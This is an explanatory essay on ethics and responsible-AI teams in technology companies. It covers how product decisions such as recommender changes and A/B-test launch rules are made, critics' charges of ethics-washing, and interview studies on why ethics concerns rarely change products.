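# Ethics work inside technology companies and why it often fails to change products

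## What does it mean to build ethics into product development?

Ethics work in a technology company is the effort to find the harm a product may do to people and to change the product to reduce that harm. Since about 2016, large companies have published ethical principles, hired staff for this work and added ethical checks to the steps before a product's release. These staff form an ethics team, whether their job titles mention ethics, responsible AI, responsible innovation or safety. They work beside product teams, which are made up of the managers, engineers and designers who build a product and answer for its results. Companies usually judge a product team by growth metrics, such as daily users, time spent or revenue. Some critics dismiss much of the ethics work as "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. Whether they are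 right depends partly on who makes the decisions about a product, which start long before launch.

### From idea to update

A recommendation feed, the list of articles, songs or videos that an app picks for each user, is an ordinary technology product. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified account of how most feeds work. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast program then narrows the remaining items, sometimes billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, and another program scores each one. The score mostly reflects engagement, the predicted chance that the user will share the item, linger on it or react in some other way, though companies also include other signals, such as the credibility of the source.

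Stray and colleagues also follow one change to such a feed, in which the operator of a news app has decided that readers should see a wider range of political views. The group, which includes staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, assembled this composite case from its own experience because companies publish little about how they engineer values into large recommenders.

Many of the people involved at the idea stage are not engineers. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists business executives, product managers, compliance officers and sales teams among them, and advises companies to document their decisions because early choices affect every later stage. According to *Making the Right Thing* (2025), some technology and consulting firms let a central governance team choose which AI projects to pursue, and practitioners in the study rejected some concepts mainly on ethical grounds. An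 ethics team involved this early can still ask whether to build the product at all. For the news app, it would ask whether more varied articles make readers more tolerant (the evidence is mixed) and whether some readers will become more opposed to views they dislike.

The team begins the design by turning "diversity" into a number. Raters might read sets of articles and judge whether each set contains constructive contributions from several perspectives. Engineers then train a model on those judgments to score any list. Product teams usually choose the metric, which gives them a good deal of influence over what the feed shows. Ethics staff can contest the definition at this stage, and a few experiments have brought in people from outside the company. The team also decides whether to place articles from other viewpoints under each story or change the ranking itself. Suppose it changes the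 ranking.

Engineers write the code and test it on past data before any user sees the result. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes an AI system that now does most of this work at DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. The system proposes changes to the app's recommender, writes the code, and trains and evaluates the models. Logs from several months record 1,586 completed evaluations. Engineers still choose which changes reach real users.

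An A/B test shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes a typical rule for deciding whether to launch a change. The company ships it only if at least one "success metric" shows a statistically significant improvement and every "guardrail metric" shows no unacceptable decline. A significant fall in certain quality measures also blocks the launch. Since a change must pass every guardrail, each added guardrail makes a launch less likely. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives an example from Spotify in which the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played. Netflix has considered similar rules for tests that aim to raise engagement. One of them, described in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*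 (2025), is to launch the version with the largest significant gain in a chosen metric.

An ethics team can influence the decision at this point if it persuades the company to measure a harm and treat the measure as a guardrail. Guardrails vary in how strictly they are enforced. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, blocks any change that severely worsens a guardrail measure, but *AgentX* (2026) describes the thresholds mainly as a way to flag risks for human review. A change that does moderate damage can get an exception if its benefit is large enough. For the news app, the new ranking might raise diversity but lower engagement, and people inside the company would then negotiate whether the gain is worth the loss.

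The next step is the launch review, which a product must go through before release. At NetEase, reviewers look at the offline evidence, the effects on users, the business guardrails and the readiness of the code, then decide whether to release the change to everyone. A company can add a review for harm at the same stage or run one separately.

Product teams keep making decisions after release. Another team may adjust the ranking for its own reasons and undo the gain in diversity without noticing, so product teams often limit how far later changes may reduce diversity. They also watch for bugs and shifts in the audience. Finding out whether readers have become more tolerant takes surveys and field research, which ethics staff can propose or carry out.

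### Older ideas and new scandals

People wanted to settle questions of value during design before companies had ethics teams. In value sensitive design, which Friedman and colleagues set out in 2002, designers identify everyone a product affects, learn what those people consider important in life, and build those values into the technology. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) applied this approach to commercial recommenders. The researchers took a list of values from earlier literature to two focus groups of six or seven people, each including people who build recommenders, researchers and frequent users. They kept every value that either group thought vital. Privacy by design applies similar reasoning to personal data. Engineers limit from the start what a product collects and keeps, instead of adding protections to a finished system.

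Companies began to pay for ethics work on a large scale only after a series of scandals, which Green (2021) recounts in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk-scoring algorithm used in criminal courts mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants, though other researchers disputed whether this amounted to bias. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested data from the Facebook profiles of more than 50 million people (later revised to 87 million) to target advertising for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook had known about the harvesting by 2015 and had not told the users. Also in 2018, the website Gizmodo disclosed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage through Project Maven, and Google engineers organised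 against it.

Many people in the industry and in universities put these events down to a lack of attention to ethics. On this view, engineers lacked principles to work from and training in ethical reasoning, so the natural remedy was to provide both. Companies also faced outside pressure. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at large technology companies for *Owning Ethics* (2019), and nearly all of them named that pressure as a primary reason their jobs existed. One also gave a business reason, saying that ethics never makes money, "but ethics can save you a lot of money".

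Statements of principles multiplied fastest. Green cites a study of 36 prominent documents on AI principles, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. A 2019 count found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide, with more than a third from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. The documents mostly named the same values: transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm.

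### What each form of ethics work can require

Microsoft, Google and IBM had all published AI principles by 2018, with lines such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly". A line like that gives engineers a general aim but not the test to run or the result that is good enough, so a company that wants its principles to bind product teams has to write rules under them. Microsoft's rules are in its Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. The current version, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), sets core requirements for AI models, platform services and applications, and further requirements for particular cases such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

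A code of conduct is easier to enforce on individuals, because an employer can discipline those who break it and require everyone to take a course on it. About 99% of Microsoft employees have completed the latest training on its business conduct standards, which covers responsible AI. But employees only have to take the course, and managers decide what to do with what they learn. In a survey of product managers, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found that 42.6% had taken training in ethics or responsible AI.

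Checklists prompt a product team to consider particular harms, and toolkits help it measure them. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, for example, check whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI. Few of those people knew about the toolkits before 2022, but studies since 2023 describe active use. Some companies have also made checklists compulsory and audit the answers. A company can therefore require a team to run a test and record the result, but the result is only advisory unless a rule also sets a threshold for release.

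Other companies have people within product teams who can advise on ethics. Microsoft has "champions" in its product groups who offer expertise and help colleagues apply its Responsible AI Standard from day to day. A proposal called embedded ethics goes further and would place trained ethicists in development teams from the start of a project. An ethicist on the team can learn of a problem while it is still easy to fix, but can only try to persuade colleagues unless the company also grants the ethicist some authority over the team.

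Central ethics teams work across the whole company. Their leaders are often "ethics owners", a term Metcalf and colleagues use for employees who are formally responsible for ethics and oversee its integration across many divisions, usually without control of any product. *Too Big a Word*, an essay from the research institute Data & Society, places them between the legal department and the product teams, where they coordinate review boards and develop procedures. Executives decide how much authority such a team has. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI examines "sensitive uses" of AI, meaning uses that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Employees submitted more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026. The company describes the office's role as oversight and guidance. In the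 OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft makes a firmer commitment for its most advanced models, which is to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce by changing the product.

A launch review can have more formal power than any of these because a product cannot be released without passing it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that approves model releases, as well as expert risk reviews for applications. But reviewers need not be ethics staff, and Meta has moved to automate some of its reviews. Employees quoted in OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), an NPR story, said Meta has had to review its products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. Fortune (2025) noted that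 people had carried out nearly all of the company's privacy and integrity reviews. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* describes internal documents that showed a plan to give AI up to 90% of risk assessments. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel or complex ones.

Outside advisory boards are the furthest removed from product development. Their members can question executives and make recommendations, but the company decides what to show them and whether to follow their advice, unless it has committed to do otherwise. A board of insiders can have the same limited role. Google's council on artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most tasks) is made up of senior managers and directors of its parent company, and it also gives only perspectives and recommendations.

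### From "ethics" to "responsible AI" and "safety"

In 2019 Metcalf and colleagues described ethics as "arguably the hottest product in Silicon Valley's hype cycle". Data & Society distinguished four meanings of the word: moral justice, the main concern of critics outside the companies; a company's own values; legal risk; and compliance, the daily work of documentation, testing and review. Ethics owners had trouble saying where their work belonged among related functions such as legal, safety, content moderation and policy.

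Companies now more often call this work "responsible AI" or "safety" than "ethics". Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer. Google's report on its "responsible AI" governance opens with a foreword by its vice president for trust and safety. Google also has a separate Frontier Safety Framework for severe risks from advanced models, such as cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. "Responsible AI" usually covers fairness, transparency and privacy, while "safety" is the more common term for dangerous misuse and loss of human control. But the boundary is loose, and Deng and colleagues searched for studies under "ethics", "fairness", "harm" and "safety" and reviewed them as a single field.

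The change of name leaves the staff in much the same position. An analyst might find that a hiring tool rejects too many women, while a safety evaluator might find that a chatbot helps with cyberattacks. They need different skills, but both have to take their findings to someone who controls the release. Their influence depends on who can overrule them and whether the person controlling the release has to act on what they found.

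## What do critics claim, and what would prove them right or wrong?

Critics of ethics work in technology companies make three different complaints, often in the same article. The first is that much of the work changes no product. The second is that it changes products only where the ethical choice also helps profit or quality, or where the law requires it. The third and harshest is that the work does more harm than good because it helps companies put off regulation. Each complaint needs its own evidence, since a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

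### What the evidence would have to show

Critics claim that much ethics work changes nothing. To support this, they could take a large sample of ethics reviews and show that most of the products came out unchanged, or that reviewed products harmed people as much as similar products that nobody had reviewed. A single product that a company withdrew after a warning would disprove only the stronger claim that ethics work never matters. Outsiders can rarely test this because companies seldom publish what their reviewers advised or which products they dropped.

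Sociologists call the gap between what an organisation professes and what it does "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the offices and rules that outsiders expect because these make them look legitimate, while daily work carries on much as before. A company that promises fairness but never tests its products for bias has decoupled policy from practice. Practice can also be decoupled from outcomes, when staff do everything the policy asks but the people affected are no better off. For example, a team might run its bias tests on the wrong data and release a hiring tool that still rejects qualified women. The figures that companies publish about their ethics work, such as how many employees took a course or how many cases an office examined, can show that staff follow the policy, but finding out whether the policy does any good requires evidence about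 the products and the people they affect.

Some critics claim that ethics work succeeds only where it suits the business. If they are right, companies will accept a mitigation that costs little or attracts users, but refuse one that reduces revenue or delays an important launch, unless the law requires it. A company that gave up a large sum for ethical reasons, with no legal duty to do so and no prospect of earning it back, would be a counterexample. But almost any sacrifice might help a company's reputation in the long run, and a critic who counts all such benefits as profit makes the claim impossible to refute. A fair test would specify in advance how soon the benefit has to arrive. Even if the critics are right, ethics work can be useful, because an ethics team may discover that a product fails for some of its users, and the company may gladly fix a problem that nobody else had looked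 for.

Critics who say ethics work does net harm have to show that lawmakers delayed or weakened a rule partly because of it, and that this did more damage than the ethics work prevented. Legislative records and lobbying documents might show why lawmakers held back. Evidence that laws grew out of published principles, or that lawmakers were never going to act, would weaken the critics' case. An ethics team could improve dozens of products and still give a legislature a reason to wait, so the quality of its work inside the company isn't enough to determine whether the critics are right.

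### Principles that nobody has to follow

Green sorts the objections to technology ethics into four limits: its principles lack any means of enforcement, companies absorb it into their business logic, it concentrates on individual engineers and design choices, and companies use it for ethics-washing.

Green calls ethics principles toothless because they are too abstract to guide a decision and nobody can enforce them. The ethics boards at Google and at Axon, a maker of police technology, had no independent power to veto a project. Green also finds it strange that published principles agree so closely, since they followed scandals that people disagreed about deeply. Companies can all endorse fairness if none has to say what it means for a particular product.

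Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives reasons to expect principles to work less well in AI than in medicine. The principles published by AI companies and governments closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. But doctors share a common aim, the patient's health, while the people who build an AI system, the organisation that buys it and the people it is used to judge may want quite different things. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first, whereas company employees owe that kind of duty mainly to shareholders. Hospitals face financial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps it from overriding the patient's welfare.

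Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and its rules often came out of disasters. Nazi human experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses in the U.S. Tuskegee syphilis study helped bring about a research law in 1974 and the Belmont Report on research ethics in 1978. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. Unlike doctors, who usually see their patients, they may also never learn whom a design choice harmed.

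Medicine has also tested ways to turn principles into daily practice, through ethics committees, licensing and the discussion of past cases. In AI, someone has to choose what "fairness" means at every step from the principle to the code, and wide agreement on the principle doesn't justify any of those choices. Methods for bringing values into design exist, but Mittelstadt objects that they mostly organise discussion, and that a team that follows one faithfully may still struggle to show how far the finished product reflects the values. Finally, a doctor who does wrong can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. Most countries let software engineers work without a licence, so one who breaks a professional society's code risks little more than expulsion from the society.

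Mittelstadt's comparison gives good reasons to expect failure but doesn't measure it. It also doesn't rule out AI development acquiring what it lacks, as medicine did. Mittelstadt thinks this is unlikely in the near term, but he proposes starting by licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is more drastic, calling the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define a word like "sustainability" to fit what it already does, and even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because Munn considers the industry around them unethical in its ordinary conduct. He cites a survey of more than 200 women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and computing degrees that leave ethics for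 the last few sessions "if time allows". He largely agrees with Green about the principles' toothlessness.

Munn has some direct evidence about developers. McNamara and colleagues ran an experiment in which they told software developers and students to consider a professional code of ethics. The instruction made no discernible difference compared with a control group. In interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI, everyone agreed that ethics was important, but everyone said their development practices did not take it into account. These results fit the complaint that much ethics work changes nothing, at least where the work consists of a document. They are less informative about an office that can delay a release. The interviews are also several years old, and the review by Deng and colleagues found that developers have used fairness toolkits more actively since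 2023.

Mittelstadt cites broader evidence from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. So the critics seem right that a published code achieves little by itself, but "useless" is too strong for codes in general.

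Defenders of guidelines reply to Munn that people who disagree about the exact definition of privacy still agree about many violations of it, and that a guideline can require a company to choose a definition and publish it. Some vagueness is also unavoidable. If one group of borrowers defaults more often than another, an algorithm that predicts defaults imperfectly cannot both give the two groups equally reliable scores and make mistakes about them at equal rates. That conflict lay behind much of the dispute over the criminal risk scores that ProPublica examined. A principle that set one measure of fairness for every use would therefore often be wrong, and it makes more sense to have the company choose a measure for each use and defend it.

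The defenders add that Munn picked weak examples. Some guidelines contain dozens of specific requirements, and many already ask for the audits, transparency and consultation that Munn recommends instead of principles. Of the 84 guidelines in the 2019 count, 73 mentioned transparency.

This is a fair answer to the charge that principles mean nothing, but a count of documents is little evidence about products, and some of the detailed requirements are hard to check. One set of guidelines asks a company to establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", and an auditor would struggle to say whether it had. The defenders mostly accept the critics' point about enforcement and say that it has to come from elsewhere. Their example is the CE mark, which manufacturers often apply themselves to certify that a product meets European safety standards. But European law requires the mark,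 and authorities can act against a company that uses it falsely. The example suggests that self-certification can work when a regulator can enforce it, which is close to what the critics say.

### Ethics on the company's terms

Green expects that even a company that gives its principles some force will interpret them in ways that suit the business. In his account, companies mainly adopt ethics to avoid damage to their finances or reputation, and their staff look for arguments that ethics is good for business. A LinkedIn engineer, for instance, defended fairness by arguing that a biased product limits the growth of its user base. An outside researcher who worked on a stalled effort to reduce harassment on Twitter came away thinking the company was "more sensitive to deflecting criticism than in solving the problem of harassment".

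Metcalf and colleagues trace this pattern to three beliefs, or "logics", that are common in Silicon Valley. They drew on fieldwork, documents and interviews with 17 people, most of whom led teams or had responsibility for ethics in their job titles.

Meritocracy is the belief that people succeed because they are able, and that able people can handle whatever task comes up, including ethics. Companies that hold it trust their engineers to decide whether a feared harm is realistic, and engineers can dismiss a concern on technical grounds. The belief also encourages people in the industry to dismiss regulation by legislators who get technical details wrong. When a product causes harm, the company can blame an individual's poor judgement and leave its structure unchanged.

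Technological solutionism is the belief that technology can solve social problems. When companies apply it to ethics, they treat a dispute over values as a search for the right checklist or software package. One management consultant told the researchers that AI would cause no problems as long as the data was good and the team had checked it for fairness. Metcalf and colleagues worry that such tools give teams a false sense that they have "done" ethics once they finish the checklist.

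Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. A senior research leader said employees would ignore an ethics process that got in their way and added no value, "because they don't have to". An executive feared that following rules its rivals ignored would put a company "at a disadvantage". Some interviewees therefore wanted regulation, which would bind their competitors too.

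According to Metcalf and colleagues, ethics work that follows these logics can go wrong in two ways. One is that companies may come to treat ethical mishaps as normal. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the NASA decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan found that engineers and managers had followed rational risk procedures and had gradually come to accept repeated warning signs as ordinary. NASA's practice matched its policy, so decoupling does not explain why the procedures failed to prevent the disaster. NASA at least knew which losses it could not tolerate, such as the death of a crew, whereas technology companies have no comparable list and reward people for breaking rules.

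Companies may also copy one another's blind spots, a pattern Metcalf and colleagues call "blinkered isomorphism". (Sociologists use "isomorphism" for the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike.) A company learns about its rivals' public disasters but rarely about the products they decided not to launch. It therefore prepares for the kind of scandal that has already made headlines, and the whole industry neglects the same everyday harms.

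The interviews show what the people in charge of ethics think stands in their way, but not how many products changed. Metcalf and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was too early to know whether the work would succeed. The secrecy they describe is also a problem for the critics, because the public hears about harmful products but rarely about cancelled ones. A list of scandals therefore can't show how often ethics work fails.

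The complaint that companies never put ethics before profit is also hard to test, because a company's motives can't be inferred from its share price. Green reports that Facebook and Twitter saw their share prices fall quickly after they announced spending on privacy, security and the fight against abuse and misinformation. He takes this as a sign that ethics and the business model conflict, and it probably is. But the companies did announce the spending, which could count against the complaint. It would still fit the complaint if they expected public anger or new laws to cost them even more, as they may have.

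Green objects that focusing on engineers and design makes people ask how to build a product better when they should sometimes ask whether to build it. A toolkit can help an engineer correct a model that makes more errors about women than about men, but it does nothing about a business that depends on collecting as much personal data as possible, or a company with too much market power. Individual engineers also have little say over strategy. Executives can split a controversial project among several teams so that few employees know its purpose, and engineers who protest often resign while the project continues. Green thinks many of the real improvements came from organised workers and outside pressure.

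This criticism fits toolkits and training well. It is less convincing for companies that let a central team reject a project at the idea stage, though the executives who set up such a team can also limit which questions it asks.

### Ethics in place of law

One argument that ethics work does harm is that it can take the place of law. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, observes that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology can turn to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. Wagner describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which the speaker blamed on the British government. Wagner warns that talk of going beyond the law can become a way to ignore it.

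Wagner finds a similar confusion in government. In 2018 the European Commission planned to base voluntary guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which already had legal force. People whose rights a company violated could not enforce these guidelines in court. The Commission hinted that stricter rules might follow but did not say what would trigger them. He calls the result "potential fundamental rights", since it might take many public violations before the Commission made them binding.

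Wagner doesn't reject ethics work altogether, and he lists six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- Everyone with a stake in the technology takes part early and regularly.
- Someone independent and outside the organisation oversees it.
- The organisation is open about how and why it reached its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify its choice of them.
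- It doesn't use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
- It explains how its commitments relate to existing law and what happens when they conflict.

An observer could check most of these criteria, which makes the list more useful than a general accusation of bad faith. But a company could meet all six and still fail to reduce harm, so they can only show how seriously it has set up the work. Judging the results requires other evidence.

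Green supports the charge of ethics-washing with accounts by people who took part. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Four of its 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger worked on "Red Lines" that AI should never cross, and said industry representatives watered them down. Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked in an AI ethics group there and collaborated with the Partnership on AI, a coalition that large technology companies founded. Ochigame concluded that talk of "ethical AI" served an effort to avoid legally enforceable limits. Some readers objected that this gave too little credit to the many people who had exposed harms and won reforms. Others who had done such work agreed with Ochigame and said they had never considered it part of "AI ethics".

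Green draws a parallel with the 1970s, when biologists alarmed by calls for public control of genetic engineering held a conference at Asilomar in California. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the scientists presented the remaining issues as technical problems for biologists to manage. They wanted to convince politicians that biologists could govern themselves.

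These accounts are good evidence that companies and scientists have tried to use ethics to keep control for themselves. It is harder to show that the companies succeeded. Showing that they delayed regulation would also require estimating what legislatures would have done without the principles, and slow lawmaking has many other causes.

Munn makes the fullest case that ethics work does harm. He follows the legal scholar Paul Nemitz in arguing that the attention to ethics lets companies operate for years without the threat of fines or lawsuits. He also says it wastes resources, because in a "zero-sum world" money and expertise that go into principles cannot go into audits, better data or work with the communities that AI harms. But this assumes companies would otherwise have spent the money on something better, and they might just as easily have spent it on marketing. Some of the alternatives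 Munn praises also came from company ethics work. He recommends datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, and model cards, which report how a model performs for different groups. Green lists both among the tools that ethics teams at Microsoft and Google developed.

Principles can also lead towards law. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, used a discussion document on ethical design as the starting point for several technical standards, and regulators can build on standards. Mittelstadt would count the principles a success if AI ethics eventually produced a legal framework that gave developers clear duties towards users. Whether the critics are right about net harm therefore depends on what governments did afterwards as well as on what companies intended.

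Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) warns critics against "ethics bashing", which means treating all ethics as corporate publicity or as a poor substitute for law and politics. Bietti argues that a person who calls an ethics board a sham, or who says that a company should face stricter laws, is already making a moral judgement and needs moral reasoning to defend it. A later version, in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), gives the example of surveillance. Someone who objects to surveillance because it causes discrimination may be satisfied with rules that reduce the discrimination, while someone who thinks that covert surveillance denies people equal respect may want to ban it. The choice between regulating and banning depends on an ethical argument that no statute can settle in advance.

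Bietti defends moral philosophy more than ethics teams, and concludes that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong", partly because a company that values ethics for its reputation or profits has already lost much of what makes ethical inquiry worthwhile. An essay in Ethics & International Affairs (2025) describes a related abuse by some critics, who use the word "ethics" as a crude way to stop a debate.

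Critics continue to accuse AI companies of ethics-washing as the companies hire more ethicists and philosophers. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, note that technology firms have created "symbolic ethics offices", advertised them as proof of good behaviour and later closed them. Barker, in *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, reports fears that philosophical research is becoming an extension of the laboratories' marketing, since even philosophers who can work freely ultimately answer to investors. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a post on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, says companies typically hire AI ethicists for "rubber-stamping their latest project" and refuse any change that would slow development or hurt profits. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, add that the ethicists may be in no position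 to notice this, in which case their sincerity is poor evidence that their work has any effect.

A company's self-interest is also poor evidence that its ethics work changes nothing. Critics who allege ethics-washing often prove the motive without proving that the company's conduct stayed the same. A company may create an ethics team to calm the press, and the team may then find a serious flaw that the company fixes. The people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed held jobs that outside pressure had largely created, but they were trying to build practices that product teams could use. Motive matters more for whether a team keeps its influence. As Mittelstadt points out, the risk to a company's reputation affects its decisions only as long as the public remembers the scandal, so a team created because of bad publicity may lose its influence once the publicity stops.

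## Why do ethics concerns so often fail to change a product?

A concern about a product can fail at several stages. The ethics team may hear of the product too late, or the product team may have no time for them. Otherwise, the ethics team still has to measure the harm, propose a mitigation and persuade someone to schedule it before the launch. The person who decides is usually judged on other metrics.

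Two interview studies cover most of the path from an ethics concern to a product change. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology or consulting companies. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 engineers, product managers, researchers and others who worked on AI ethics at eight companies in the United States. Most of these 26 worked for companies with at least 80,000 employees.

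### Finding out in time

Ethics staff often have to look for products to work on. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues about an ethics team that had its own product managers, engineers and designers but "no actual responsibility for any product". Every team in the company used AI, so the ethics staff had to find teams willing to work with them. Ethics staff learn about new products mainly through colleagues they know. An applied researcher said the team relied on "folk knowledge" to work out what to audit, and a product manager said product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret.

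Product teams may not know whom to ask, either. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company. Six people are far too few for an estimate, but one of the longer interviews was consistent with their answers. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He added that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was "well-managed", although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

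Open hostility seems to be less common than indifference or lack of time. Most of the ethics workers in this study described product teams as agreeable, and some were surprised by how welcome they felt. Teams that refused typically said they had to get to launch. Since product teams don't have to cooperate, ethics staff focus on the interested ones and sometimes give up on the others. This is a poor way to choose which products get attention, because a team's goodwill is weak evidence of how much harm its product could do.

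Even willing teams tend to ask for help late, after they have trained the model. By then it is late to propose leaving AI out of a feature, which several interviewees recalled as the best solution to some problems. A team that discovers a fault in its training data has to collect or label new data and train the model again, and there is rarely time. Because of this, one engineer interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues reported now concentrating on fixes that a team can apply at the last minute.

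### Measuring a harm that nobody has to fix

When ethics staff get access to a product, they have much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, this is because measuring a problem doesn't interfere with the product team's other goals, while fixing it may reduce revenue, remove a feature or delay the release.

At one company, the ethics team built a fairness metric into the platform that engineers used for A/B tests. Engineers could see how a change affected fairness alongside its effect on the business, and the ethics team no longer had to persuade each product team to run the test. But product teams did not have to act on a bad result, and a participant said that getting the metric included was one thing, but "having people take action on it is another".

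The measurements can be hard to make. One product team did not give the ethics staff access to a test version that matched what users would get, so the staff had to write programs to scrape data from the product. Many companies lack data on their users' race or sex, so some ethics teams use language, region or postcode as rough substitutes. When ethics staff introduce engineers to a fairness toolkit, the engineers reasonably ask what score they have to reach. One interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues remembered being asked whether it was 80% or 85%, and often had no legal standard to point to.

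Ethics staff may also need stronger evidence than their colleagues do. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to assess whether the company should slow some activity on its platform to prevent harm. To convince anyone, the intern's team would have had to show that the company would lose more money by not slowing the activity than by slowing it. The intern saw no evidence that strong during the internship, and without it the company kept favouring engagement. A product manager, by contrast, can promise a specific gain in the team's main metric by the end of the quarter. When an ethics team succeeds, the harm doesn't happen, so the team's contribution is hard to prove even afterwards.

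Some harms are never raised because nobody looks for them. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who build or evaluate AI at the large technology company where the researchers worked. A safety analyst there said that tests covered gender, race and religion but that disability "was never a focus area". A data scientist found speech recordings that were impossible to understand, which a colleague thought probably came from people with speech disabilities. The data scientist could not confirm this and had no plan for handling such recordings, so left them out of the analysis. A speech product could do well on the remaining recordings and still fail the people whose recordings were excluded.

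Small samples cause similar trouble. The company aimed for about 10% of participants in its user studies to have a disability of any kind, which meant two people in a study of 20. One researcher wanted to study employees with assistive devices but first needed approval, a requirement meant to protect those employees' personal data. The approval took so long that the team moved on to other priorities, and the study never happened.

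### The deadline

An applied scientist on an ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the company had brought the team in to reduce the problems with a major product before its release. "You have 3 months before we ship", the scientist was told. The team was to do its best, but it did not matter what the team found or thought.

This company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but it had set the launch date before the ethics team started work, so the team could only influence what it had time to fix. Other participants said that formal procedures do help. At companies with established launch reviews, ethics staff could sometimes require essential changes before release and schedule slower ones for later versions. They had more bargaining power than colleagues who had to ask for favours, though the product team still owned the product.

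Short planning cycles make slow mitigations hard to schedule. Product teams usually set goals for two weeks to three months at a time. If a mitigation takes longer than that and isn't one of the team's formal goals, the team can postpone it every cycle without ever deciding against it. Some ethics staff therefore agree to spread their requests over several releases. They get more of the work done this way, but the first users receive a product with faults the company already knows about.

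Product teams under pressure also choose quick fixes. Before public demonstrations of one company's new products, someone introduced a company-wide list of blocked terms, which broke other systems. Such a list can stop an embarrassing answer without changing the model that produced it. The applied scientist who had been given three months guessed that product teams would choose these "band-aid" solutions nine times out of ten when responsible AI staff were not involved.

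In another dispute, the ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests because people might misuse the answers. The product team saw answering them as an exciting selling point. After some argument, it accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system but would not restrict this feature.

Managers sometimes refuse when ethics staff ask for a delay, as Ali explained in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023). The refusal may turn out badly. Participants who worked on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that their companies had known about problems that made the news after a release but had not fixed them. But some ethics staff defended early releases. One agreed with a decision to launch a new technology as openly experimental, since users would expect mistakes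 and the company would learn how people used it.

### A decision that belongs to someone else

Many of the ethics staff in this study did not want the final say. They thought their job was to supply good analysis, and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. The applied scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated by the compromises product teams made for speed, but still thought product managers should decide.

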